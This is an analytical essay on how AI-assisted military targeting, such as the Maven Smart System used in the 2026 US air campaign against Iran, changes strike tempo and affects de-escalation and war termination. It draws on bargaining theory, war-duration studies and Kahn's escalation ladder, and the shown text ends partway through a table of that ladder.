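# How automated targeting tempo affects de-escalation and ending wars

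## What automated targeting does and how its tempo is measured

Automated targeting is the use of software, including AI, to find, identify, rank or assign targets for attack, whether or not a person approves each strike. Ukraine, Israel and the United States have used such software in wars in the 2020s. The United States relied heavily on this software in the air campaign that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Tempo is the rate at which a force takes targets from detection to a finished strike. Militaries usually report it as targets struck per day.

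People disagree about how a high tempo affects the length of a war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, has said that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). On that view, an enemy loses its launchers and radars before it can rebuild them, and might give up sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). When that article appeared, the war had lasted almost nine months and had not ended.

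De-escalation is a fall in the intensity or scope of fighting, and it can happen while a war goes on. A ceasefire stops the fighting. A settlement resolves what the war was about, or at least fixes how the parties will handle it. By early November 2026, the American campaign against Iran had de-escalated a long way without a settlement. Strikes had shrunk from hundreds of targets a day to limited raids, one of them on a single air-defence system, according to AP's *US military carries out new targeted strikes on Iran* (2026). Qatar was still presenting proposals on Iran's nuclear programme to officials in Tehran.

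High tempo might prolong a war in three ways. It could leave the two sides too little time for signalling, so that the next wave of strikes lands before an opponent has read a pause or a warning and answered it. It could produce faits accomplis, such as the killing of a leader or the destruction of an industry, that the other side must either accept or fight to reverse. And it could weaken political control if a campaign strikes its targets faster than leaders can reconsider its purpose. All three effects depend on how fast strikes happen, and published figures measure several different things.

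### The kill chain

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess) and calls the sequence a kill chain. For a mobile missile launcher, finding means that a sensor, or an analyst looking at its output, detects a possible launcher. Fixing means confirming what it is and working out its coordinates. Tracking means watching it so that the coordinates stay correct. In the target step, staff decide whether to strike it, choose a weapon and an aircraft or battery to deliver it, and get approval. Engaging means firing the weapon. In the assess step, analysts work out what the strike did and whether another is needed.

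Targeting used to be slow. Alex Hollings's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* (Sandboxx, 2026) describes F-16s that circled for hours over Middle Eastern battlefields waiting for permission to fire, while people on the ground worked through drone video, weapons stocks and tanker schedules on eight or nine separate systems. Much of the delay was clerical. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the think tank CSIS.

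Software now gathers much of the information used for targeting. CENTCOM's version of the Maven Smart System, which drew on 179 data sources in 2024, puts them on one map. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, draw boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a test in which AI alone reached 44 percent precision, people alone about 85 percent, and people using AI cues on where to look more than 95 percent. With those cues, people needed about an hour for work that had taken more than 320 minutes.

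Klare writes that in the target step, operators can call up target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the software ranks the entries by importance. A recommendation tool then compares the aircraft and batteries within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and drafts a plan that covers the direction of attack and the munitions. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let staff query all this in ordinary English. After a strike, the system can use the damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

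Software has shortened the engagement step of targeting less than the other steps. It can send a fire order to an artillery unit as soon as someone approves it, but an aircraft sent to strike Iran still has to fly there.

Tempo is the number of complete targeting chains a force carries out in a day, which is different from the speed of each chain. In a first trial in late 2020, soldiers and Marines took 743 minutes to pass the location of an inflatable tank from the detection software to a missile launcher. By August 2024 the hand-off took under a minute, according to a general speaking at a conference covered in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. These times are for one target at one link in the chain, and a force with very short delays but few bombs will still have a low tempo.

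### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classes Maven as a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to people. Maven passes fire orders to artillery units only after a human approves. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once an operator has switched it on. Such weapons are older than Maven. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators chose that mode.

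*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that this officer could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. When targets are approved this way, a person still formally makes the decision but contributes little to its substance.

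The distinction still matters for tempo. Decision support requires someone's attention for every strike, so the number of people authorized to approve strikes limits the rate, while autonomous weapons don't have this limit.

### Maven's reported figures

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers sift drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it early and withdrew after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-integration company, then became the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, the programme's central software platform. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps adapted the platform for targeting through a series of exercises starting in 2020. Probasco found that in those exercises a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff.

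Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. It had 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Sixteen months later, a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had by then replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

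American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Officials at Whitworth's old agency also described a tenfold increase to Manson, followed by a fivefold one. According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, American forces went from hitting under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, then to 5,000 once large language models joined the platform. GZERO Media instead reports the last two figures as the number of targets the system could process in a day, which is more believable because no published count of American strikes comes close to 5,000 in a day.

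The tenfold figure also explains less about the opening day than it seems to. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against that set of targets (IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, 2026). Mark Cancian and Chris Park also write in CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* (2026) that the pilots worked from a long-standing CENTCOM list. Maven therefore did not find a thousand targets that morning, though it probably helped assign weapons to them. How much it helped is not public, and the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to discuss its performance with Pigman for *AI at war* (2026). The US military's own historical comparison was also more modest, putting the firepower of the first 24 hours at roughly double that of the first day in Iraq in 2003, according to *Record pace of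 strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm.

CENTCOM then published running totals in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), a successor for *The First 29 Days* (2026) and an *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) dated 6 April. Dividing the increase between consecutive totals by the number of days between them gives the average pace for that period.

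| Period | US targets struck by the end of it | Average per day within it | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (28 February) | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | CSIS |
| Days 2–4 | over 2,000 | about 330 | Airwars |
| Days 5–13 | about 6,000 | about 440 | CENTCOM |
| Days 14–29 | over 11,000 | about 310 | CENTCOM |
| Days 30–38 | over 13,000 | about 220 | CENTCOM |

CENTCOM rounds its totals, so the last average could be off by about 100 either way. The pattern matches Cancian and Park's account, in which the pace eased after the first day, picked up between days 7 and 10, and then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

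The table leaves out Israel. Defense Department officials gave a joint total of more than 15,000 targets by day 14, and Cancian and Park attribute over half of it to Israeli strikes, which makes the coalition's tempo more than double the American one. Counts of targets, strikes and bombs are also not interchangeable. Airwars points out that one target may take several strikes and one strike may use several bombs, that militaries choose which of these numbers to release, and that there is no agreed ratio for converting one into another.

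### The "1,000 an hour" figure

Army leaders also have a goal much higher than these daily counts. Probasco wrote in August 2024 that they wanted firing units to make one thousand high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. Whitworth repeated the figure in 2025, again as a vision that Army leaders were trying to meet. Neither account reports anyone reaching it.

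Other versions of the 1,000-an-hour figure used different units. Army Times, reporting on Probasco's study, put "probe 1,000 targets per hour" in its headline and described 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as the ultimate goal. Defense News used the verb "hit", and the summary in SDQuébec's *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) describes a team of 20 or fewer identifying and striking that many. By 2026, sources were describing the figure as a capability rather than a goal. Hollings wrote that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that CENTCOM claimed to be generating 1,000 an hour.

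The earliest and best-documented version of the 1,000-an-hour figure is an Army goal for decisions, which grew out of the 18th Airborne Corps exercises. Decisions are different from nominations and strikes. A staff that reviews 1,000 candidates and rejects 900 has made 1,000 decisions, nominated 100 targets and struck none. The figure is implausible as a strike rate, because at 1,000 an hour American forces would have struck all the targets of their first 38 days in about 13 hours.

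### Time per target

Dividing the available time by the number of targets gives a rough estimate of how long each one can be considered. At 1,000 decisions an hour, each gets 3.6 seconds. If targets are handled one after another around the clock, each gets 2.88 minutes at 500 a day and 4.8 minutes at 300 a day.

These calculations assume that targets are reviewed one at a time, but real staffs work in parallel. If 20 people share 1,000 decisions in an hour, they can spend an average of 72 seconds on each. If two people must check every candidate, each person has 36 seconds to do so.

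The number of targets in preparation at any moment equals the number struck per day multiplied by the days each one takes to prepare. The standard American cycle for planned air strikes lasts 72 hours, so a force that strikes 500 planned targets a day has about 1,500 in preparation, each with three days between the commander's guidance and the strike. For targets on an old list, that interval may be years.

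Adding analysts does not speed up approval when one person must approve every target. A commander who approved 500 targets individually over a 12-hour day would have about 86 seconds for each. The commander could avoid this limit by approving whole lists or letting subordinates approve targets, but either choice changes who actually decides.

Urgency, as well as the number of targets, can shorten reviews. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through based on existing technology, an analyst has three minutes to check the evidence against a man whom software has scored as a likely fighter, and skips part of it. The time is short because the software has classified the threat as imminent, so the same thing could happen on a day with only one target.

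### What still limits tempo

If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day and American forces struck 300 to 500, something other than analysis was limiting the number of strikes. Cancian and Park point first to munitions. Long-range missiles such as the Tomahawk are scarce and cost around $3.5 million each, and CENTCOM probably rationed them after the first day. Once Iran's air defences had weakened, aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs that cost under $100,000 each. Aircraft then became the constraint, because they need maintenance and their crews need rest. CENTCOM reported more than 11,000 combat flights in the 29 days in which it struck more than 11,000 targets, or about one flight per target, although each flight did not necessarily strike exactly one target.

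Planning takes up much of the rest. In the 72-hour cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, commanders have 12 hours to set objectives. Staff then spend 24 hours developing and nominating targets and another 30, partly overlapping, matching those targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. Writing the order takes six more hours, and it goes out 12 hours before the flying day begins. Only a few alert aircraft stand by for targets that turn up late. Staff have done much of this work in spreadsheets and slides that rarely agree with one another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could shorten the cycle considerably, and that the main obstacle is access to data that units keep in their own files. They see the same problem in artillery resupply, where faster firing uses up ammunition sooner and reports on remaining stocks are often wrong. These limits could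 ease within a few years.

Weather can interfere with detection. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed their algorithms getting worse as conditions changed and had to ask the developers for a fix. Damage assessment also slows targeting, because planners need to know whether a strike worked before deciding whether to repeat it, and software that reads reports quickly still has to wait for a person or sensor to observe the site. A force can also run short of targets. Cancian and Park think the American rate of adding new ones probably fell once the original list ran out, because staff must identify and validate each target and plan an attack on it. Israel had used AI to overcome a target shortage in Gaza.

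Legal review also limits tempo, but commanders can decide how much time to give it. The law of war requires an attacker to verify that a target is military, to treat a person or object as civilian in case of doubt, to take precautions that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Verification takes the most time. American maps did not show that a site in Minab, once part of a military base, had long been a school, and a strike there on the first day killed more than 170 people. Dorsey and Moffett argue that some states now skip to the last of these duties, accepting a certain level of civilian harm as proportionate instead of taking the time for verification and precautions.

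## Why wars end when they do, and what faster fighting changes

Most wars between states are short. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) found that the median war over the past two centuries lasted about four months and that 72 percent ended within a year. The tenth of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 percent of the battle deaths. A theory of war termination, the process that stops the fighting and settles the terms, has to explain both the short wars and the long, intense ones. Faster targeting might affect the two groups differently, because they seem to have different causes.

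In *Every War Must End* (1971), Fred Iklé, a strategist who later became a senior Pentagon official, complained that governments plan their campaigns in detail but hardly plan how to end the war. A military staff can calculate how many flights it will take to destroy an airfield, but it has no comparable method for working out how losing the airfield will bring the enemy government to accept terms. Software such as Maven speeds up the calculations that staffs could already do.

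### The bargaining account

Political scientists now usually start from the puzzle in James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) of why states fight wars even though wars are costly. If two governments could foresee the result of a war, they could agree to that result in advance and avoid the costs of fighting. Those costs therefore create a bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to further fighting. Lake and Wan (2025) conclude from this in *Paradigm Shift* that greater power gets a state a better deal but doesn't by itself make war more or less likely. To explain a war, one has to explain why the two sides failed to reach a deal within the range.

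Fearon gave two main reasons. One is private information. A government knows more about its own forces and determination than its opponent does, and it has a motive to exaggerate both, so the opponent can't easily tell an honest claim from a bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would accept today fails because one doesn't trust the other to keep it later. Weisiger adds a domestic explanation, in which leaders fight for their own benefit while the public bears the losses.

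Fighting can solve the information problem. In the early 2000s R. Harrison Wagner, Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner, Branislav Slantchev and Robert Powell modeled war as a way of learning. In a typical version, the two sides alternate between offers and battles. An extreme opening offer fails and a battle follows. Both sides learn something about their relative strength that neither could fake, and the next offer is more realistic. The war ends when one side accepts an offer or collapses.

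Weisiger argues that battles tend to bring the two sides closer to a settlement, even though a victory may make the winner greedier, because the loser is usually more surprised and so changes its expectations more. In 1859 Austria expected to overrun Piedmont before French help arrived, while France and Piedmont expected to take both Lombardy and Venetia. Defeats convinced Austria that its aims were unrealistic, and France dropped its claim to Venetia as it became clearer that Prussia might join the war. The two sides settled after a few months, with Austria giving up only Lombardy.

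On this account, the pace of fighting matters. Poland and the Bolsheviks barely fought each other early in their war of 1919–21, so each could keep hopes that were incompatible with the other's. In 1967, by contrast, six days of intense fighting were enough to align the expectations of Israel and its Arab opponents.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting the war to its finish would cost each of them 5. A has a 0.7 chance of winning and knows it. B thinks there is a 10 percent probability that A's chance is 0.7 and a 90 percent probability that it is 0.5.

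A expects to win 70 and lose 5 by fighting, so it will refuse anything below 65. B estimates A's chance of winning as 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52. B therefore expects to keep 48 and lose 5 by fighting, which leaves it 43, so it will offer A at most 57 and they cannot reach a deal. If B knew what A knows, it would offer up to 75, and any split giving A between 65 and 75 would suit both.

Suppose A and B fight a series of engagements, and A wins each with the same probability as it would win the war. B starts with odds of 1 to 9 that A is strong. Each win for A multiplies those odds by 1.4 (0.7 divided by 0.5), and each loss multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3 divided by 0.5). B's best offer rises by 2 for every ten percentage points of credence that A is strong, and it reaches 65 when B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. For B to offer 65, the evidence therefore has to multiply its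 odds by 9.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each win for A adds 0.336 to the total, each loss subtracts 0.511, and the target is the logarithm of 9, or 2.197. Because A really wins 70 percent of the time, the average gain per engagement is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or 0.082. Dividing 2.197 by 0.082 gives about 27 engagements. A record of 19 wins and 8 losses would be just enough.

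Fighting 27 engagements takes about four weeks at one a day and about three days at ten a day. The strongest theoretical case that a faster tempo shortens wars is that B needs a fixed amount of evidence, and a faster force supplies it sooner.

Tempo also changes the costs of war, but its effect on them is less clear. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, argues that military AI could affect every basic part of the bargaining model (the chance of winning, the costs, the demands and the uncertainty), in different directions. In the example, if fast strikes raise B's expected cost of fighting on from 5 to 13, B will offer 65 straight away, without learning anything new. But if automation also protects A's own forces and cuts A's cost from 5 to 1, A will hold out for 69, and B will have to become 70 percent sure that A is strong before it offers that much.

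| Change to the example | Credence B must reach | Average number of engagements needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27 |
| A's cost falls from 5 to 1 | 70% | 37 |
| B's cost rises from 5 to 13 | 10%, where B starts | 0 |
| A's strikes succeed 95% of the time if A is strong and 90% if it isn't | 50% | about 130 |

The last row stands for air strikes on fixed sites, which tend to succeed whichever belief is right, so each success gives B very little reason to change its mind.

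### What B can learn from air strikes

A force that strikes 300 targets a day would complete those 130 strikes in less than half a day, so volume can make up for weak evidence, but only if the evidence bears on what the two sides disagree about. If B always expected to lose its radars, losing them on schedule won't change its position. B may be counting on its ability to hide missiles, keep its government together, or outlast A's patience.

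The calculation also assumes that engagements are independent, but strikes from a single list are not. Three hundred strikes on one day share the same intelligence, planning software and weather, and they meet the same air defences. Under the standard statistical correction, if the results within a wave of n strikes have a correlation of ρ, the wave carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent strikes. With a correlation of 0.1, a wave of 300 and a wave of 3,000 are each equivalent to slightly fewer than 10 independent strikes, so B needs about three waves to reach the equivalent of 27 engagements. With a correlation of 0.5, each wave is equivalent to about 2 independent strikes, and B needs around 14 waves.

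These correlations are only illustrative, but with any positive correlation, making a wave bigger beyond some size gives B almost no new information. B learns more from a new kind of test, such as its own attempt to rebuild or shoot back. The pace of those tests depends on B's repair crews as well as A's software.

Both sides must also see the same results. B often knows before A does whether a launcher was a decoy or had already moved, and B has to guess how many long-range missiles A has left. CENTCOM's running totals for Iran counted targets struck, so how many strikes achieved anything is still open to dispute. As a result, the same week of bombing can encourage both governments.

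B might draw the wrong conclusion even from accurate information. The pace of American attacks on Iran fell by about two-thirds after the first day, so an opponent who extrapolated from that day would have overestimated the later pace. One who watched the pace fall might have concluded that the attacker was running short of weapons and that it was worth holding out.

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) proves that, in the very long run, information about relative strength makes peace more likely, as the standard account predicts. It also proves that after a limited number of noisy signals, the risk of war can be higher than with no signals, even when everyone reasons correctly. The worked example partly illustrates this. A loses the first engagement 30 percent of the time, and when that happens, B's credence that A is strong drops from 10 percent to about 6.

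Strikes are weaker evidence of resolve than of capability. A government's resolve depends on how much it values what is at stake and how little weight it gives to the suffering. Weisiger notes that in the 1999 Kosovo war, Slobodan Milošević couldn't tell from NATO's bombing whether the alliance would also send ground troops. He could infer little more than that NATO had some resolve.

Lindsay thinks that automation makes a government's resolve harder to judge. A government may rely on AI-enabled forces because they are the most effective way to hurt an enemy, or because it can't bear casualties of its own, and the enemy can't tell which. An enemy that suspects the second reason may test it, for example by attacking civilians. Gartzke and Walsh, whom Lindsay cites, found that militants in Pakistan carried out more attacks on civilians after drone strikes. But Lindsay also doubts that automated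 war will spare governments heavy losses in practice. Both sides in Ukraine use drones in a long war of attrition with heavy losses, and a government that keeps accepting such losses does show resolve.

Secrecy is a further difficulty, because a state can only deter or coerce with a capability its opponent knows about. Many uses of military AI depend on surprise, and revealing them lets the opponent prepare. Lindsay concludes that if AI increases a state's power without reducing uncertainty about that power, miscalculation becomes more likely. This mostly affects how wars start. Once a state uses a capability in combat, its opponent sees at least part of it, and a fast opening campaign has the advantage of revealing more of the attacker's capability early than a slow one does.

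AI may also make it cheaper for governments to study their opponents in private, but this doesn't reliably lead to peace. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, political scientists at Caltech, modelled states that can pay to learn privately before they bargain. The risk of conflict was highest when learning was moderately expensive. Making it cheaper from there lowered the risk, even though states learned more and the gap between what each side knew widened. So a fall in the cost of intelligence from very high to moderate may make conflict more likely.

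### When trust is the obstacle

More evidence does little to solve a commitment problem. If A and B in the example agree that A's chance of winning is 0.7, any split giving A between 65 and 75 should work. But suppose they also agree that A is growing stronger and that its chance next year will be 0.9. A will then refuse anything below 85, which leaves B with 15 at most. By fighting now, B can expect 30 less its costs, or 25. If B cares mostly about the years after the shift, it will fight, and A's promise to stick to 70 won't help, because nothing would force A to keep it. Since neither side is mistaken about the odds, ten engagements a day would only confirm the 0.7 that both already accept.

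Dan Reiter argued in *How Wars End* (2009) that fear of the enemy breaking a peace agreement can keep a government fighting after the news from the battlefield turns bad, as it did in Britain in the summer of 1940.

Weisiger tested the idea on 103 interstate wars. He measured fear of the future by how far the two sides' relative capabilities had shifted in the ten years before each war. The measure is rough and misses the Crimean War, where Britain feared a Russian gain that had not yet happened. For wars that follow a small shift, his model predicts a median length of under two months, with only about 6 percent lasting more than a year. For wars that follow a large shift, it predicts a median of about half a year, with more than a third lasting more than a year.

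The difference is even greater for wars that end by agreement. The sides typically settled in about three months after a small shift, but after a large one, fewer than a quarter of wars were predicted to be settled within two years.

In the worst cases, one side decides that its opponent is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement. Weisiger thinks this happens when a state attacks because it fears decline and the victim, who had no plans against it, dismisses the stated fear as an excuse. In 1864 Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil because he feared that Brazil and Argentina were closing in on his country. He then attacked Argentina too. Brazil's emperor concluded that nobody could make peace with him. The war lasted six years, until López died in battle, and killed more than half of Paraguay's people. Very fast opening strikes might encourage the same conclusion,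 because a government that loses a thousand sites in a day may find it hard to believe that the attacker wanted only a limited concession.

If side A can strike quickly, side B may also find a ceasefire less attractive. A could use the ceasefire to restock and then hit a thousand targets in one morning, whenever it chooses, so B has to worry about what A will demand later. B may prefer to keep fighting while A is short of weapons.

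However, speed can also remove the need for trust by winning the war outright. Weisiger found that large prewar shifts in power delayed settlement but hastened conquest, because states that fear the future tend to gamble on quick, risky offensives. Conquest in his data means that the losing side can no longer organise resistance, and 28 of the 103 wars ended that way. Mostly, only armies that can occupy ground can win like this. Air strikes alone can wreck an opponent's forces, but the war may still not end until the opponent signs an agreement or at least stops fighting.

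Faster fighting might instead remove the cause of the fear. If B's weapons programme is why A expects to decline relative to B, and A can destroy it in a week, A has less reason to keep fighting. This depends on whether the damage lasts and whether A believes it will. Weisiger's cases are discouraging, since preventing a decline usually required an unusually large victory.

Evidence from diplomacy also suggests that trust often matters more than information. Shannon, Morey and Boehmke's *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration* examines military disputes between states from 1950 to 2000. Disputes were shorter when both states belonged to international organisations designed to ease commitment problems, but membership of organisations that could only reduce gaps in information made no difference. Most such disputes never become wars, so the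 result applies only indirectly to ending wars.

### Leaders who fear punishment

A leader may keep fighting a war that the country would be better off ending. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that this depends on what happens to leaders who lose. A democratic leader who loses a war probably loses office but faces no further punishment. A dictator can usually use force to stay in power after a modest defeat. Leaders of partly democratic states are in the worst position, because defeat may well remove them and no rule of law will protect them from prison, exile or death. This gives them a reason to gamble on an unlikely victory instead of settling.

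If Goemans is right, a leader who expects prison after any defeat, small or large, loses nothing personally by fighting on, so learning of losses sooner won't lead that leader to settle. Weisiger, however, found no support for the claim that losing partial democracies fight longer. When he allowed for a nonlinear effect of regime type, they fought for about as long as losing autocracies, while losing democracies settled sooner.

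He attributes that last result to what the public knows. A leader who fights for private reasons has to keep persuading everyone else that the war is worthwhile, and battlefield events gradually make that harder. Intense fighting speeds this up, because people pay attention to wars that kill those they know. If the public isn't watching closely, leaders can continue wars over narrower policy goals for years.

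By this reasoning, automated targeting has opposite effects on the two sides' publics. The people under attack learn quickly how the war is going, at least in the places that bombs hit. The attacker's public sees few of its own soldiers killed and may take little interest, so its leaders can continue the war for longer than they could if casualties were heavy. They may also find it easy to claim success, because a rising count of targets looks like progress.

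A country that is losing a war sometimes ends it after a new government takes over. In *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), Weisiger found that leaders with no political ties to whoever started the war were more likely to come to power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it once in power. The effect was strongest in autocracies. Killing a leader from the air is different because it can remove the person who would have negotiated.

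### Evidence on intensity and the length of wars

No dataset of past wars records targets struck per day. The nearest measure is intensity, which Weisiger defined as the rate of battle deaths adjusted for population. In *Logics of War*, he first found that intensity had no reliable effect on how soon wars reached a settlement, across 77 wars. When he then let the effect vary with the size of the prewar shift in power, intense wars settled faster if the shift was small and more slowly if it was large, as the theory predicts if fighting resolves information problems but not commitment problems.

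The statistical support for this is weak, because both relevant estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimated benefit of intense fighting is largest in wars that tend to be short already, and it disappears when the shift reaches about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average war in his data had a shift of 0.28, so the estimated effect of more intense fighting on how quickly a typical war settles is close to zero.

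Weisiger's later paper, *Learning from the Battlefield*, used better data, which included when each participant's battle deaths occurred in every interstate war on a standard list. He reported that settlement became more likely as total fighting grew, and that states were more willing to make concessions after their battlefield results worsened. Short spikes in intensity did not make settlement more likely.

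The thousand targets of a first day look like a spike in fighting, and evidence from past wars suggests that a spike doesn't bring a settlement. But a force that keeps up 300 to 500 strikes a day also accumulates a great deal of fighting in a month. Past wars can't show whether leaders respond to the amount of fighting or to the time they have to absorb the results, because the two mostly grew together before automation. If leaders need the time, compressing the fighting would do very little to end a war sooner. Some theorists, including Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, expect leaders to change their minds slowly because they start with different ideas of how wars work.

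Other features of a war predicted its length better than intensity did. Rough terrain made wars longer, as did guerrilla and punishment strategies, while fast manoeuvre warfare made them shorter. Relative military capability had no reliable effect once Weisiger controlled for the other factors.

### When talks end wars

In *Words of War* (2025), Eric Min recorded fighting and talks for every day of 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. The two sides were not talking on 83 percent of those days. About a quarter of the rounds of negotiation (49 of 189) led directly to the end of the war.

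Governments often avoid talks because asking for them looks weak. In the Russo-Japanese war of 1904–05, the only negotiations began 95 percent of the way through the war. By then Russia had lost at Mukden, where the two armies together took over 150,000 casualties, and then at sea at Tsushima. The delegations agreed on a treaty within a month. In the Falklands war of 1982, an American mediator was at work three days into the war, but those talks failed while British ships sailed south.

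Min thinks outside pressure explains the difference, since the United Nations and other post-1945 institutions have made it much easier to apply. Talks took place on 11 percent of war days before 1945 and 28 percent afterwards. To measure the battlefield's effect, Min calculated how much the previous sixty days of fighting had favored one side, then estimated how each one-unit increase in that imbalance changed the chances that talks would start and the chances that they would succeed.

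| Effect of a one-unit rise in recent battlefield imbalance | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that talks start | up 15% | up 9%, not statistically significant |
| Chance that talks under way end in settlement | up 27% | up about 120% |

The estimate of 120 percent is imprecise, with a plausible range from 18 percent to more than 300, but the effect is clearly positive. Since 1945, one-sided fighting has not reliably led governments to negotiate, but it has made the talks they do hold much more likely to succeed. This is the best historical support for the idea that a fast campaign could shorten a war. If strikes make one side's advantage obvious in two weeks instead of two months, talks in the third week are more likely to succeed.

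Min also found that the recent trend in the fighting mattered more than the overall imbalance since the first day, which had almost no link to talks in either period. A campaign that does most of its damage at the start and then slows down may therefore lose its diplomatic effect over time. Min measured lopsided runs of battles, which are different from lopsided counts of targets. Iran could lose thousands of sites and still contest what it cared about most.

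*Painful Words* (Min, 2022) compared transcripts of the Korean War talks with daily reports of military operations and found that negotiators were more stubborn when the fighting was fierce and neither side was clearly winning. Each side was trying to look determined. A high tempo on both sides, as in an exchange of missiles and drones, could have the same effect for as long as neither gains a clear advantage.

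Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, offers a rival to the information account that gives speed a different role. He points out that about a quarter of wars are between states with a tenfold difference in military capacity, and it's hard to believe that the weaker side didn't know it was weaker. In his model, both sides know each other's strength but not whether the opponent will ever compromise, because a few governments fight for reasons such as vengeance or national identity and never give in. A weak state that endures heavy losses gradually persuades the strong one that its government may be one of these, and the strong state begins to make concessions.

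More active fighting speeds up this contest and pauses slow it down, so Ramos-Mercado's model also predicts that a higher tempo brings agreement sooner. Using an expanded version of Min's data, he found that a day of talks during a pause in major battles tended to precede more fighting later. This pattern alone doesn't show that the pause caused the extra fighting, since states may pause in the wars that are hardest to end. He tried to address this problem by using changes in national resources that the fighting governments couldn't control, which gave a much larger estimate of the effect. Bombing pauses also serve as signals, which his model leaves out.

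In the model, military superiority makes a weak state more likely to give in before a war starts, but not once both sides are fighting. Ramos-Mercado finds that a state's bargaining power during the war, meaning its chance of getting its way, falls as the losses it inflicts on its opponent rise. If so, a force that does more damage by striking faster may get an agreement sooner but on worse terms.

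Mediators face a related problem, because talks held under outside pressure are less likely to end a war than talks the two sides start themselves. In Min's data, a war was almost 12 times as likely to end on a day when the two sides were talking on their own initiative as on a day without talks, but only 2.8 times as likely when they were talking under outside pressure. Min argues that governments under pressure can talk without wanting peace, and use the time to regroup or to shift the blame for the war. Outside parties have brought about 49 of the 73 rounds of talks in the data since 1945, compared with 27 of 116 before.

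He found some evidence that this works. After talks failed, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked. An attacker whose main advantage is tempo therefore has a reason to refuse to pause for talks, since each quiet day lets the other side repair and move its launchers.

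## Escalation ladders and the time needed for signals

An attacker that pauses gives up some of its gains, but pausing is also one of the clearest ways to show an enemy that it might be ready to stop. Governments at war often can't talk openly, so they convey much of their intent by what they attack and what they leave alone. These signals take time to work because the other side has to notice them, work out what they mean and decide how to respond. Most of the theory about how enemies interpret one another's actions comes from the Cold War.

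### Kahn's ladder

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known model of escalation in *On Escalation* (1965). He described a crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union as a ladder of 44 rungs. On rung 1, an "ostensible crisis", neither side takes the other's demands seriously (The Harvard Crimson, 1965). On rung 44, "spasm war", a country fires its whole arsenal. *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022) lists all the rungs, which fall into seven groups separated by six thresholds.

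| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Threshold at the top of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Central sanctuary (the superpowers' own territory) |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | City targeting |
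| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | None |

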